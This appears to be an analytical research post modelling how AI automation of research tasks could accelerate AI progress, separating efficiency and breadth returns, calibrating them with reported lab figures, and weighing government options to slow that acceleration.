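AI can't yet do 93 percent of research tasks. Anthropic's figure for work done with only high-level supervision was 26 percent in August. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, so their time horizon on this work is roughly a few hours. In Tadepalli's sample, tasks of up to four hours make up 26 percent of all working time. The match with Anthropic's figure may be partly luck, since researchers choose which tasks to delegate.

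While AI can do so few tasks, learning new ones can raise research effort as well. Let w be the percentage by which research effort rises when AI labour rises by one percent. Better technology then has two effects on research. It adds AI labour, which contributes w × r_E to the strength of the loop. It also shrinks the human-only share, which contributes (1 − w) × r_C, minus a loss of w × r_C × (1 − α)/α from spreading AI labour over more tasks. Adding these up gives

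strength today = w r_E + (1 − w/α) r_C

This formula follows from Tadepalli's equations and holds until AI can do more tasks than it has labour for. If AI labour is scarce, w is close to α, so the second term is close to zero and new abilities help little. If AI labour is plentiful, w is small and nearly everything depends on breadth.

Suppose AI can do 26 percent of tasks and supplies 0.43 times as much labour as the human staff. With σ at 0.61, w is 0.24. Then

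0.24 × 1.07 + (1 − 0.24/0.26) × 3.45 ≈ 0.57

before rounding w, which is almost exactly Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. The same model can therefore produce a loop that is too weak today and an acceleration in the long run, with no change in r_E or r_C.

It also explains why Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of different loops, whereas Tadepalli finds that neither effect can replace the other. In the short run the effects add up, so fast progress in breadth can make up for slow progress in efficiency. As technology advances, w moves towards one if efficiency is the weaker effect and towards zero if breadth is, so the formula reduces to r_E or r_C alone.

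The example assumed much less AI labour than OpenAI's running times suggest. If AI labour were 3.1 times the human staff, w would be only 0.08 and the strength of the loop about 2.5, so progress would already be accelerating strongly. But METR's measurement at Anthropic and the calibration with the capabilities index both suggest a strength nearer 0.5. The difference could be because running time overstates the useful labour of agents about sevenfold, or because the breadth returns are about 0.7 instead of 3.45. In the second case, breadth would be the weaker effect and progress would eventually fade.

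These figures combine data from two companies, so we can't use them to determine which explanation is right. But the breadth returns implied by Anthropic's task catalogue were also just under one. Both comparisons with real work give much lower breadth returns than the time horizons do, which is a reason to doubt that efficiency is the weaker effect as often as it is in the simulation.

### Should governments limit efficiency or breadth?

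Tadepalli concludes from the simulation that a government that wants to slow AI progress should prioritize efficiency. In the model, holding r_E at or below one would prevent a software intelligence explosion however many tasks AI learned to do. At the central estimate, r_E would have to fall by only about 6 percent, while the breadth returns would have to fall by about 70 percent to have any long-run effect.

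The 6 percent is a poor guide to how strict a limit would have to be. If the true r_E were 2.5, near the top of the simulation's range, a government would have to reduce it by 60 percent. The limit would also apply to a ratio that nobody can observe directly. Efficiency in this model includes any improvement in how well AI does tasks it can already do, so a rule that covered only the cost of running AI would leave developers free to raise r_E by improving quality.

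The model holds compute fixed, but a developer could also get around the limit on efficiency by buying more chips. The limit would therefore have the effect Tadepalli describes only if compute were limited too.

The case for targeting efficiency reverses if breadth is the weaker effect. With σ at 0 and a tail index of 0.52, breadth returns are 0.53, and lowering r_E from 1.07 to 1 would not change the long-run pace. The case can also reverse in the short run, even if Tadepalli's central estimates are right. In the example where AI labour is 0.43 times human labour, a 10 percent cut in breadth returns weakens the loop slightly more than a 10 percent cut in efficiency returns. When AI labour is 3.1 times human labour, the breadth cut weakens the loop nearly 30 times as much as the efficiency cut. A government that cares mainly about the next two years might therefore do better to restrict which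 research tasks AI performs.

Requiring people to keep a fixed share of research tasks could prevent an endless acceleration, because the returns to breadth would fall to zero. Inspectors could more easily check whether a person approved an experiment than measure efficiency. If people kept 5 percent of tasks, research effort could rise at most 20-fold at a σ of 0, but about 2,200-fold at a σ of 0.61, by which point it may be far too late to stop the acceleration. Whether the rule would work therefore depends on σ, the parameter researchers know least about.

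Chan and colleagues propose a speed limit on the growth of capabilities instead. The limit would apply to the results of research, so a government could enforce it without knowing whether efficiency or breadth was holding progress back, though it would need a reliable measure of capabilities. They also want companies to report how far they have automated research and how they divide their research spending. The spending figures would be especially useful because, if a company divides its budget well, the share of its labour spending that goes to running AI is approximately w. Regulators could then estimate how much of today's feedback comes from each effect.
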